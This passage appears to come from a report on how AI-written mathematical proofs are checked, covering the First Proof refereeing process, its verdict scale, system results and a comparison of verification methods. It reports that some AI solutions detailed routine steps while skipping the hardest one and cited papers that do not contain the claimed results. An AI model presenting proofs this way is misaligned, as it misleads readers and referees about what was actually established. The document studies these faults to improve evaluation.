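The organisers recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem, and gathered them at Harvard for two days in June 2026. Each solution had a random animal name to hide which system wrote it. Two or three referees reported on each solution, making at least 78 reports in total. An editorial board then read the reports and gave each solution one of four verdicts.

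| Verdict | Meaning | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | Yes |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Yes |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | No |
| Reject | The strategy can't clearly be saved | No |

Some referees weren't sure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers asked them to imagine a mathematician in the field fixing the gap. The revision was minor if the referee was confident enough in the fix not to need to see it.

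This test is sensible for research, but olympiads use a different one. Anyone could repair the symmetry solution by adding a square, so a referee would probably be happy not to see the correction. The referee might accept the solution with minor revisions, whereas an olympiad scheme would give it at most 1 mark out of 7. A judge tuned on olympiad marks could therefore disagree with research referees even if it read every proof correctly.

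Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and two more received a solution that needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. The referees often found solutions that treated routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest one, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Some solutions also cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. Both faults are hard for an LLM judge to catch, because careful routine work makes a proof look rigorous and checking a citation means reading another paper.

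Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, 2026). The graders were paid, and the meeting compressed a process that usually takes a journal six months or more. Writing the solutions was much cheaper. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the four systems, reports that the simplest entry, a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro, cost about $12 per problem.

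In the third round, whose solutions appeared in October 2026, a wrong proof could score as low as −1, while a blank page or an admitted partial result scored 0. This scoring rewards the same restraint as BrokenArXiv, but on true statements. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the penalty accounts for the burden on referees of reading a wrong proof, and warns against pooling the results with the second round's because both the problems and the scoring changed.

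*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems correctly, GPT-6 Astra seven, and Siege three. Siege declined to submit solutions to Problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10 and scored 0 on each.

The same paper reports results from its own system, Ansatz, on these problems. A second language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers. The paper describes these grades as comparisons of statements, not reviews of proofs, so they aren't comparable with the referees' scores.

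### Comparing the routes

| Method | What a good result establishes | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | The formal statement is true | Writing the formal proof, and a person to check the statement | The written argument, and results that are too hard to formalise |
| BrokenArXiv | The model didn't claim to prove this false statement | Finding false claims, and a cheap judge | Whether any proof of a true statement is valid |
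| AI search for errors | A confirmed error is real | Minutes of a person's time per report | Errors that the model didn't report |
| Expert refereeing | Two or three specialists found nothing serious | For First Proof, 30 experts for two days | Errors that all the referees missed |

BrokenArXiv's questions are fairly inexpensive to produce. An edition of ArXivMath, which uses the same extraction stages, takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review.

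For a single new proof, it makes sense to search for errors first, since one confirmed counterexample can save others from reading the proof. Finding no errors is weak evidence that the proof is correct, so it still needs one of the other checks.

The idea behind BrokenArXiv can also help here. If a theorem about plane graphs needs the graph to be connected, the marker can remove that assumption and ask the same model to prove the false version. If the model produces an equally confident proof, it has missed where the proof needs the assumption, and its original proof deserves a closer look at that step.

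If the only question is whether the theorem is true, a Lean proof and a careful reading of its formal statement are enough, without refereeing the written proof first. If others will reuse the lemmas or the method, someone also has to read the written proof or compare each lemma with its formal counterpart. When a full Lean proof takes too much work, it may still be practical to formalise the one step that everything else depends on. The First Proof referees' experience suggests choosing the hardest step, because AI solutions most often skipped it.
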